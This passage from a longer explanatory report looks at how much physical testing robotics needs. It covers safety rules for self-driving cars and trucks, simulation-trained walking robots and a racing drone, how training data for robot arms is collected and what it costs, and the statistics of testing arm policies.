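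An earlier draft of the rules would have made companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core safety information. The DMV dropped this requirement after companies objected that they couldn't tell which changes were material. A company that updates its software every week therefore doesn't have to submit a new safety case every week, though the DMV can still request one. The rules don't slow development much as a result, but the DMV may not have reviewed the evidence for the version on the road.

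### The UN and British rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in the first treaty will accept one another's approvals, but those that have joined only the second, including the United States and China, will not have to. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

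The UN rules require road trials but set no minimum mileage. A company must combine these trials with simulation and track tests, and show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the drafters chose a safety case over a single performance threshold.

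A company that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulator is credible. Under earlier UN guidelines, it does this by checking the software for errors, comparing its predictions with physical tests, and estimating how far off they could be. An amendment proposed in June, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes, would also require companies to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. These requirements don't settle how closely the predictions must match the tests. UN working groups are still discussing when companies may replace physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

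Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no minimum mileage either. It directs ministers to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The Act leaves the details of the required evidence to later regulations, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. Since Britain also backed the UN rules, companies will probably submit much the same evidence there.

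One provision of the Act, directly relevant to Cruise, makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require. Regulators who approve a car based on the company's own argument have to be able to trust what the company tells them.

### Driverless trucks in Texas

Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 with few conditions. A company had to insure and register the vehicle, fit it with a recording device, and make sure it could obey traffic law. A 2025 law requires commercial driverless services to get state authorization, but a company qualifies mainly by certifying that it meets the conditions and giving emergency services a plan for dealing with its vehicles. Texas doesn't require a minimum number of test miles, a validated simulator or a safety case.

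Companies still test a great deal in Texas. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. By then, its trucks had driven about 3 million miles under human supervision, three times the total California now requires, and Aurora had written a safety case that Texas did not require. About two weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said the truck didn't need one.

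The example suggests that California's million miles would have required little extra driving from Aurora, except that half of them must be driverless. But one company isn't much evidence about the others. Aurora had investors, customers and a truck manufacturer to satisfy, and a poorer or more reckless company might have stopped testing much sooner.

| Rules | Minimum road miles | Simulation | Safety case |
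|---|---|---|---|
| California, cars | 50,000 with a driver, then 50,000 without | Can support a permit change but not replace the miles | Required |
| California, heavy trucks | 500,000 with a driver, then 500,000 without | Can support a permit change but not replace the miles | Required |
| UN | Road trials, with no set mileage | Accepted if the company shows that it is credible | Required |
| Britain | None in the Act | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations |
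| Texas | None | No requirement | No requirement |

### Legal minimums and the limits of evidence

Until April 2026, California kept driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds off its roads regardless of how much testing they had done, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The state then set the required test distance at a million miles, a change that did not coincide with any new discovery about trucks. In 2023 the governor had vetoed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads, as Mishra (2026) recalls, and Covington reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to challenge the new rules in court. The legal minimum could go up or down again for reasons that have little to do with safety evidence.

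Even if California abolished its mileage rule, a fault that injures somebody once in 50 million miles would still take about 50 million miles of driving to show up by chance. Engineers can shorten that wait by finding the fault at their desks. Lawmakers can't shorten it and can only decide whether the public should take the risk in the meantime. All the rules above let cars onto the road long before driving alone could prove that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

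The best argument for a mandatory minimum test distance is that a company can't avoid it by writing a persuasive safety case. The company's engineers choose which hazards a safety case covers, and Cruise's engineers would probably have left out a pedestrian thrown from another lane. On public roads, other people create the hazards. California requires companies to test throughout the conditions in which they intend to operate, so they can't drive all their miles on one quiet street. Regulators can also verify a distance far more easily than they can judge a simulator.

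The argument against a minimum mileage is that distance poorly measures what a company has learned. A company may learn less from 50,000 uneventful miles than from a day of well-chosen track tests. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver before October 2023, so the present minimum would not have kept them off the road. At the rate given in the recall notice, a company driving 100,000 miles would have between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of having such a crash. Raising the minimum to tens of millions of miles would make such a crash more likely to occur during testing, but it would require exposing the public to a very large fleet of unapproved cars.

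A small minimum mileage is probably worth requiring as a check for gross faults, since it takes a taxi company only days and might stop a careless one. The extra miles for each permit change are harder to justify. A company whose simulator has correctly predicted the road results of several earlier changes would learn little from another 25,000 miles. A small trucking company could spend 100 days driving the 250,000 miles California requires. If AI lets companies improve their vehicles much faster, they will have to meet that requirement more often, and California could reduce the delay by accepting results from a proven simulator in place of some of the miles.

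## Walking robots and racing drones trained in simulation

Self-driving cars have needed years of road driving, partly because no simulator predicts well how other people will behave. Walking robots mostly have to deal with the ground, so researchers have been able to replace far more of their physical practice with simulation. A four-legged robot called ANYmal hiked a 2.2 km mountain route in Switzerland without falling, using a policy trained entirely in simulation. This line of research is probably the best evidence that real-world trials need not slow robotics down much.

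ANYmal is about the size of a medium dog, weighs about 32 kg and has three motors in each leg. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, used it to develop most of the methods described here between 2019 and 2022.

A robot can also learn to walk by practising on real hardware. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a four-legged robot called Minitaur this way. Long trial and error can damage a real legged robot but not a simulated one, so they designed their method to need few trials. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) say that learning a complex skill on hardware typically takes weeks or months, and that the robot may suddenly move chaotically during training.

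### Thousands of simulated robots

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics processor. All the copies use the same policy, which earns reward for moving at the commanded speed and loses some for collisions and wasted effort. Each copy takes 24 steps of a fiftieth of a second. The computer then pools the results,

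4,096 × 24 = 98,304 steps

and uses them to adjust the policy. After 1,500 adjustments, which take less than 20 minutes, the policy can climb stairs. Each copy has then practised for only 12 minutes, but together they have practised for about 34 days.

The copies start on easy ground. A copy that walks off the edge of its 8-metre square starts next time on a harder square, and a copy that covers less than half the expected distance goes back to an easier one. The researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance how fast the ground should get harder.

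Earlier policies for walking on rough ground took 12 to 120 hours to train. Cutting this to 20 minutes lets a team try dozens of versions a day, but it speeds up only the work done on a computer. A policy trained quickly in simulation can still fall over on the real robot, and the ETH researchers used three other techniques to prevent that.

### Varying the robot and the ground

A policy that has practised on only one simulated robot may come to rely on details that the real robot doesn't share. Engineers can avoid this by changing the details at random during training, which they call domain randomization. Let ξ stand for one set of details, such as the friction of the ground and the weight of each leg, and let J(π, ξ) be the total reward that policy π can expect with those details. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

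the average of J(π, ξ) over all the values of ξ that the simulator might pick

Hwangbo and colleagues thought the weights of ANYmal's parts in their design files might be off by up to about 20%, because the files left out cables and electronics. They therefore trained on 30 versions of the robot, with the masses of its parts changed by up to 15% and the positions of its joints shifted by up to 2 cm. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground and pushed each simulated robot every ten seconds.

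Too much variation in training can make a robot walk worse, since a policy that must cope with both ice and dry rock may be too cautious on rock. Making the simulator more accurate where that is easy also helps.

### Measuring the real motors

ANYmal's motors were the hardest part to simulate. Each one drives its joint through a spring, and a command passes through several layers of software and electronics before it produces force. Each layer adds a delay the manufacturer may not document.

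Hwangbo and colleagues measured the motors' overall behaviour instead of modelling each layer. They moved the real robot's feet up and down at different speeds, pushed it by hand, and recorded what the motors did. They recorded all 12 identical motors at once, so less than four minutes gave them over a million measurements. They then trained a small neural network to predict a motor's turning force from the joint's recent speed and how far it was from its commanded position. On new data from walking, the network's typical error was about a sixth of the error from assuming that motors carry out commands instantly.

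They also trained two policies without this network, one in a simulation that assumed perfect motors and the other with a conventional motor model that the team had tuned by hand for more than a week. On the robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling. Nearly all the training took place in simulation, but it would have been useless without those few minutes of real data or something equivalent.

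### A teacher with full information

A simulator also knows things that a real robot can't sense directly, such as how slippery the ground is. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this knowledge in two stages. They first trained a teacher policy that received the exact shape of the ground, the friction and the forces on each foot. Then they trained a student policy to copy the teacher using only the robot's sense of its own joints and movement over the last two seconds. The student's training minimizes

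(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and a are the actions of the teacher and the student, and l̄ and l are their internal summaries of the ground. To match the teacher's summary, the student has to work out what the ground is like from how its legs have been moving. When ANYmal stepped onto a wet whiteboard, the researchers could read a lower estimate of friction out of the student's network as soon as the first foot slipped.

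When Lee's team tried to train a similar student without a teacher, it never learned to walk. The teacher-student method came from research on driving, where its inventors called it "learning by cheating". *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review of the field, credits Lee's team with first showing that the method worked for four-legged robots.

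Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of ground heights that the robot builds from its cameras or lidar. Such maps are often wrong outdoors, because tall grass looks solid and snow may not show up. The researchers therefore gave the student a fairly good map in 60% of training runs, a badly shifted one in 30% and a useless one in 10%. The student learned to use the map when it matched the readings from the robot's legs, and otherwise to rely on those readings alone.

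### Results on real ground

| Work | Training time | Simulated ground | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | 4 hours for walking, 11 for getting up | Flat | Ran at 1.5 m/s, a record for ANYmal, and got up from all nine fallen positions tested |
| Lee and colleagues | About 16 hours | Hard hills, steps and stairs | Crossed mud, snow and streams |
| Rudin and colleagues | Under 20 minutes | Hard slopes, stairs and obstacles | Climbed stairs at up to 0.6 m/s |
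| Miki and colleagues | 120 hours | Rough ground, steps and four kinds of stairs | Completed the mountain hike without falling |

All four teams used a motor model fitted to recordings from real hardware, and none trained the policy further on the robot. The results for mud and snow are the most surprising, because Lee and colleagues had simulated only hard ground. They conclude that a simulator may not need to reproduce the variety of the physical world. Mud probably makes a foot slide or catch, much as slippery or uneven ground does, and the policy had practised recovering from both. The same policy also walked with a 10 kg load, almost a quarter of the robot's weight, which it had never carried in simulation.

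In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest run by an American military research agency, Lee's policy controlled two ANYmal robots during four one-hour missions and never failed. Miki's policy later took four robots more than 1,700 metres through the contest's tunnels and caves without a fall. ANYmal completed the hike in 78 minutes, two more than a hiking guide suggests for people, and needed human help only to refit a loose shoe and change the batteries.

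Running real robots still revealed mistakes in the simulator. Miki and colleagues first built their simulated stairs from a grid of heights, which can't represent a perfectly vertical surface. The policy learned to take advantage of the slight slope and then did badly on real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes. Rudin and colleagues had to limit the real robot's speed because errors in its height map caused trouble at higher speeds.

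The researchers needed only a few real runs to find both faults, and could correct them or work around them at their desks. Hwangbo and colleagues spent about two days designing and adjusting the reward for walking, a job that AI systems have begun to take over, and obtained their published results on the second day of experiments with the robot. On those figures, physical trials took about half of the cycle, so instant research would shorten it only from about four days to two. Earlier, hand-designed controllers typically took months to develop for each new movement.

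### Later robots and two legs

Miki's policy couldn't climb onto high ledges. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a newer version of the robot climbed a 0.9-metre platform, at times using all the force its motors could produce. The robot chose between several learned skills as it crossed randomly arranged obstacles, including some arrangements more complicated than those it had trained on.

Miki and colleagues also warned that their robot might step off a narrow cliff or miss a stepping stone, because the policy treated unseen ground as continuous. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a four-legged robot uses a single policy to cross stepping stones, gaps, hurdles and fallen branches. It briefly reaches 6 m/s while jumping down from a height, and does all its sensing and computing on board.

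The method also works for two-legged robots. Rudin and colleagues used almost the same set-up to train a simulated version of Agility Robotics' Cassie to cross the same kinds of ground. They only had to add a reward for standing on one foot. Another team had already trained a two-legged robot to climb stairs without cameras. Humanoid hardware is likely to be more expensive to test, though, because it falls from a greater height and has more parts to break.

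### A drone that raced champions

Walking robots can usually recover from a slightly wrong step, but a racing drone at 100 km/h has much less room for error. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built a drone called Swift that raced three human champions around a 75-metre course with seven gates (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). The champions flew drones of the same weight, shape and power, and had a week to practise.

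Swift learned to race in a simulator, but that alone would have given poor results on the real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the drone around the real course with a policy trained in simulation, while external cameras tracked its exact position. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position, then added the typical errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. They describe the amount of real data as small, but it applied to one drone on one course. They say the errors depend on the surroundings, the track and the sensors, so a new course would probably need new flights.

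| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. A drone exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 15 about a fifth of the time, so the races show that Swift was roughly as good as the champions, and perhaps better. It also set the fastest race time by half a second. Some of its advantage came from its hardware, since it reacted in 40 milliseconds while expert pilots take about 220.

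Swift lost four races by hitting a gate and four by colliding with its opponent. A racing team can accept that, but a delivery company could not use a drone that crashed in nearly a third of its flights. Swift also relied on the course looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The human pilots could cope with new lighting and often keep flying after a crash.

### Why simulation worked so well

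The physics of these machines is unusually easy to simulate. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that ANYmal's stiff parts and good bearings make it behave much like the idealized bodies in a mechanics textbook. Only the motors needed a special model. Usually only the robot's feet touch the ground, so the simulator has few contacts to calculate.

A computer can also easily tell whether a walking robot is succeeding by checking its speed and whether it has fallen, so nobody has to watch and score thousands of simulated robots. When engineers try the policy on a real robot, most falls do little harm, especially if the robot can get up by itself. They can therefore test a policy before they are sure it works, which would be reckless with a car on a public road.

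The physics is harder when a robot handles objects. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a humanlike robot hand, first to turn a block and then to solve a Rubik's cube. Rudin and colleagues report that training took up to 14 days for the block and several months for the cube. OpenAI used a network of thousands of processors, whereas Hwangbo's team trained ANYmal to walk in four hours on an ordinary desktop computer in 2019.

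The hand also learned a narrower skill than solving the cube. According to Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand only had to turn the cube over or rotate its top face. But the cube's 26 outer pieces rub against one another, bend slightly and snap into place, and a face slightly out of line may jam its neighbours. The fingers also touch the cube in many changing places, and a mistake can make the hand drop it.

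OpenAI handled these uncertainties with a more automatic form of domain randomization, which made the simulations more varied and difficult as training went on. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that the policy used its memory to adapt to the particular hand and cube it was controlling. The policy never practised on the real hand, but the engineers still did a lot of physical work. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, found that the joints moved differently, and corrected the simulation. They also rerouted cables and redesigned parts that kept breaking. One change made the finger tendons last five to ten times longer.

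The hand's policy got all its practice in simulation, so the hand isn't evidence that simulation fails for handling objects. It does show that computing and building the model can become enormously more expensive when a task involves complicated contact. Cheaper research would reduce both costs, but it would help less with the tendons.

### From a mountain trail to daily use

ANYmal's hike is impressive, but a single hike can't establish how often the robot falls. By RAND's reasoning about cars, a robot that fell once every 26 minutes on average would still have a 5% chance of finishing a 78-minute hike without a fall. ANYmal's record over many other outings suggests that it is much better than that. But a company that wanted 95% confidence that the robot falls no more than once every 240 hours on average, or once in a month of eight-hour days, would need 720 hours without a fall, which thirty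 robots could complete in 24 hours.

It would take longer to show that falls rarely injure people. To have the same confidence that a robot would seriously injure someone no more than once in 100,000 hours, a buyer would need 300,000 hours of operation without such an injury. A hundred robots running day and night would take about four months to reach that total. They would have to spend that time near people, on stairs and in corridors, because walking alone on a mountain would not test the risk of falling on someone.

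The policies weren't designed for that either. They follow a commanded direction, and a person or another program chooses the route. Lee and colleagues say their robot would walk off a cliff if told to. Miki's robot can see the ground, but its map contains only heights, so the policy can't distinguish a person's foot from a stone of the same size. Engineers could add a system that recognizes people and train it partly in simulation, but they would then have some of the same difficulty as carmakers in predicting what those people will do.

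## How robot arms get their training data

The method that taught ANYmal to walk works much less well for arms that handle objects. An arm folding a shirt touches the cloth in many places at once, and the cloth changes shape as it moves. Goldberg (2025) says in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that simulators get such contacts wrong because friction and small deformations are extremely hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

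Trial and error is also harder to start with arms than with legs. A simulated robot that moves its legs at random will sometimes lurch forwards and earn a reward, but one that moves its arm at random may never drive in a nail. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot failed to learn to hammer when it was rewarded only for success. When researchers also rewarded intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours of training, though its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

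Some researchers still expect simulation to work if they make it varied enough. A team at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 different environments, and a real robot trained on it could do simple jobs such as putting an apple on a plate. The team used only rigid and hinged objects, leaving cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts for later. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less hopeful about simulation, so companies are spending heavily on recordings from the real world.

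### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a large AI model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data. If developers keep adding one year of recordings every year, they will need about 100,000 years to match that amount.

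The first number is easy to check. A person reading 200 words a minute, day and night, would get through 105 million words a year, or about 10 trillion in 100,000 years. That is a reasonable estimate of how much text a recent language model is trained on.

It is much less clear that robots need the same number of hours. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that would take a person about 2,100 years to read. Using this older model as the target shrinks the gap almost fifty-fold. An hour of reading and an hour of robot video also contain very different information, so neither figure is much of a guide to what a robot needs.

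Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models, because physical work is more complicated (The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025)). But many robot policies now start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures, so they don't have to learn what a shirt is from robot recordings.

A company can also collect data faster by hiring more operators. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then recording them at work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines did useful work for customers, sorting over 100 million packages. However, all of that data comes from a narrow range of jobs.

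### Google's arms

Google had tried collecting data on a large scale a decade earlier. In a study it reported in 2016, between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over two months. The arms detected automatically whether they had picked something up, so they needed little supervision. The resulting policy failed on about a fifth of its attempts with objects not used in training.

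RT-1, a policy that Google announced in 2022, learned a much wider range of jobs, such as opening drawers and moving cans. People demonstrated the jobs by controlling the robots remotely. Google used 13 robots and took 17 months to record about 130,000 of these demonstrations, which covered more than 700 instructions. RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones.

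The arm farm gathered roughly 40,000 attempts per robot per month, while RT-1 gathered about 600 demonstrations. Demonstrations are slower than random grabs, but that can't explain all of the difference. At a minute each, RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations would take about 2,200 hours, which 13 robots could record in a week if they ran nonstop. Most of the 17 months RT-1 took must have gone to other work, such as setting up tasks, repairing robots and deciding what to collect, so they are poor evidence of the minimum time needed to collect the data.

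### The price of a bigger fleet

A teleoperation station with its robot arms costs between $40,000 and $60,000, according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*. A start-up's pitch on Y Combinator's site gives a roughly similar figure of $40,000 or more for the robot alone.

Suppose a company wants 270,000 usable hours of recordings. Each station costs $50,000 and runs 16 hours a day, 25 days a month, and operators cost $30 an hour. Potter says only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful, so suppose half of it is. Each station then supplies 200 usable hours a month, and the company pays operators for 540,000 hours of work however many stations it has.

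| Equipment | Recording time | Equipment cost | Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 stations | 135 months | $0.5 million | $16.2 million | $16.7 million |
| 100 stations | 13.5 months | $5 million | $16.2 million | $21.2 million |
| 1,000 stations | 6 weeks | $50 million | $16.2 million | $66.2 million |
| 1,000 wearable rigs at $600 | 6 weeks | $0.6 million | $16.2 million | $16.8 million |

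Going from 10 stations to 100 saves ten years and adds about a quarter to the cost, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves one more year and triples the cost. More spending can therefore remove nearly all of the recording time. The table leaves out rent and repairs, and ten stations would be unlikely to last eleven years.

Even with many robots recording at once, a company needs time to prepare and to collect data in successive rounds. To run 1,000 stations, it has to build them and train at least 2,000 operators, which would probably take longer than the six weeks of recording. It also learns what to record next by training a policy on the last batch and watching where the robot fails. If it needs five rounds, and each takes a month of training and testing, that work takes five months even with an unlimited fleet. AI could shorten the analysis in those months, but not the time the robot spends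 on the tests.

The last row of the table shows why so many companies have stopped using robots to collect their data. A person wearing a $600 rig can record a job without a robot, and a thousand rigs cost about as much as a dozen stations.

### Recording people at work

The largest reported collection of this kind belongs to Generalist, an American start-up. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. In April 2026 Generalist put the total at over half a million hours, or about 57 years. Goldberg's largest dataset was about one year long.

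Almost none of Generalist's training data shows robots. The company says it trained the base models for GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, without any robot data, using data from low-cost devices that people wear while they work. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* describes the devices as dummy versions of the company's robot hands, which people use for jobs such as fastening zip ties and opening bags of crisps.

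At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 1,700 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. Collecting the GPT-3 figure of 2,100 years of data would take about 36 years, or under four years with ten times as many people. Useful policies may need far less data than either amount.

Generalist reports that more data reduces a policy's errors predictably, according to

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

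where D is the amount of data used for pretraining, the general training that comes before a policy learns a specific job. L is the policy's error in predicting the next action, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the job. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and the next 21% would take ten times as much again. A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the job, but Generalist also found higher success rates on real robots as the data grew.

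The following success rates are from the April announcement.

| Job | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The middle columns are the better evidence that recording people helps, because the two policies differ mainly in whether they had the pretraining. Pretraining raised average success from 19% to 64%. GEN-1 had more data, but also better learning methods and practice of its own, so nobody can say how much of the further 35-point gain came from the recordings. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier policies, and needed only about an hour of robot data for each job.

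The company ran these tests itself, and it says that some other jobs haven't reached 99%. Its longest runs are impressive, but some prove less than they seem to. A robot that folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help could still fail more than 3% of the time.

The amount of robot data needed per job has kept falling. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a policy that can copy a job from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten short, simple jobs, it succeeded 59% of the time, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per job. The demonstration can come from a simulator, although the policy's pretraining included no simulated data.

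GEN-1.5 also handled some unfamiliar objects. After five minutes of demonstrations with jar lids, it could open cups and bottles that were new to it. A version that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush lifted the block with a dustpan instead. Generalist reports no success rates for these examples, so they show that the policy can handle new objects but not how reliably.

### Ordinary video

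Video costs even less to collect, because nobody has to wear special grippers. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he points out that software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Companies are therefore paying for clearer views. The start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could record its cleaners with cameras on their caps.

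*Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* describes EgoScale, a project in which NVIDIA trained a robot policy on 20,854 hours of human video. Software estimated the movements of each person's wrist and finger joints and converted them into movements of a robot hand for the policy to learn from. NVIDIA then used a small set of matched human and robot recordings to correct for the differences between the two bodies. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general policies for robots, said that its models become able to learn from human video as they grow.

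Developers can also train robots on generated video. NVIDIA used a world model to generate 50 videos of each of eight new actions and trained its GR00T N1.5 policy on them. The robot succeeded in 90% of attempts to press a button, 55% of attempts to pour water, and 20% of attempts to light a candle. The average across the eight actions was 47%, which is too low for factory work but a fair start for actions that no operator had demonstrated.

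### Policies that learn from their own practice

Demonstrations teach a robot what people do, but they contain few of the mistakes that the robot will make. Physical Intelligence started with demonstrations, using 10,000 hours of them for its first policy, π0, according to Label Studio, which sells data-labelling software. Physical Intelligence later added practice. Amin and colleagues (2026) describe its method, called Recap, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections that people make during those attempts.

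The difficulty is deciding which of the robot's thousands of small movements helped. Recap trains a second network to predict how much longer the job will take from any given moment, with failure counting as a long delay. If T is that prediction, a movement lasting t seconds has the advantage

A = T(before) − T(after) − t

Suppose the network predicts that finishing a shirt will take another 60 seconds. The robot spends 5 seconds pulling a corner flat, and the network now predicts 45 more, so the movement has saved 10 seconds. Engineers label each movement as better or worse than predicted, train the policy on all the movements and their labels, and then prompt it to produce the better kind. This lets the robot learn from bad attempts as well as good ones.

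On some of the hardest jobs, this practice more than doubled how many items the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. Physical Intelligence says that with the improved policy, the robot made espresso for an entire day and folded unfamiliar laundry for hours in a home that was new to it.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a newer policy, π0.7, matches those specialists with one set of training. It also succeeded 80% of the time at folding T-shirts on a type of industrial arm for which Physical Intelligence had no folding data. Experienced operators did about as well on their first attempts with that arm. But π0.7 couldn't load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps. The Decoder found that the training data included a similar task, so even the coached success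 may owe less to generalization than the company suggests. Physical Intelligence concedes that its dataset is too large for anyone to be certain which tasks are new.

This kind of practice is a real-world trial that better research doesn't remove. Several robots can practise at once, but the rounds must happen in sequence because each starts from the policy the previous round produced. Practice costs less if the robot is already doing paid work. A Physical Intelligence customer that packs orders reports that each new policy was faster and more reliable than the last. It still employs people to step in remotely, though it says the latest policy tires them less.

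### Touch

All of these companies may be recording the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that a robot can't learn to use its hands well from data that leaves out touch. Brooks has built robots for decades, and his current company sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for warehouse work.

His argument begins with the successes of machine learning. Speech recognition learned from sound that engineers had first split into frequency bands, using methods developed to make speech understandable over the telephone. Image recognition and language models also relied on carefully prepared data. People had long known how to record speech, pictures and text in a form that kept what mattered to people, but nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back.

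Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. Researchers have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in sensing touch in the human hand. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops a match and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies training humanoids on video alone are wasting money, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

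The usual reply is that she did light the match. People with numb fingers can still pick up a full glass, and those with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. People who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, two rigid fingers that open and close. If a person can do most jobs with a hook, a good enough policy should be able to do them with a simple gripper.

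However, the people in both examples could still feel some forces. The woman could feel them in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A person with a hook usually works it by pulling a cable with the shoulder, and can feel the tension in the cable. Both people also had a lifetime of experience with objects. The examples show that most jobs don't require sensitive fingertips, but they don't show that cameras alone are enough. Speed also matters, because a factory might not want a worker who takes four times as long.

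Results from robots count against the stronger version of Brooks's claim. He cited fifteen challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson that any eight-year-old can do and humanoids would have to master. One was hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. Generalist's robots also fold boxes quickly, which would be unexpected if Brooks were right. This may be partly because people wearing Generalist's grippers can feel what they are holding, so the movements they record reflect touch even where the recording doesn't include it.

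But folding a box is only a small part of what hands do, and Brooks was writing about humanoids that could replace people at any manual job. Holson has since set harder challenges that no robot has completed. Touch probably matters most for work such as feeling for a screw behind a panel, where a camera can't see the fingers.

Some laboratories have started to collect the missing data. At MIT, researchers attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that it copies the wearer's finger movements and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. If such data turns out to be necessary, companies can't add it to their existing recordings and would have to fit sensors to their devices and record people again. The main cost would again be wages. But first, someone would have to design a touch sensor that produces data worth recording and is tough enough to survive months of work, which would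 also require trials.

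## Testing robot arms in simulators instead of on hardware

Engineers still have to test a policy after training it, and an arm can make only one attempt at a time. Suppose a packing company wants an arm that succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. By the formula that RAND applied to cars, the arm must make about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. At two minutes each, that is 100 robot-hours. Showing 99.99% takes about 30,000 attempts, or 1,000 robot-hours.

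A factory could reasonably ask for either standard. An arm that packs one item a minute for eight hours a day would fail about once every two working days at a 99.9% success rate, and about once every 21 at 99.99%.

Ten arms running nonstop could make 30,000 attempts in just over four days, so these tests need not take long. But somebody usually has to put the objects back and record what happened. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. At that rate, testing one version of one policy on one job with 30,000 attempts would take 1,200 hours of work, which would cost $36,000 at $30 an hour.

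Most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 attempts, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). An arm that succeeded in all 40 could still fail 7% of the time. Some laboratories now use trained models to judge each result and reset the scene, which saves labour but not robot time.

The robot time needed also grows with the number of candidates, and faster research would produce more of them. Telling an 80% success rate from an 85% one takes 900 runs per candidate, so comparing 50 candidates would take 1,500 robot-hours.

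### Running a policy inside a world model

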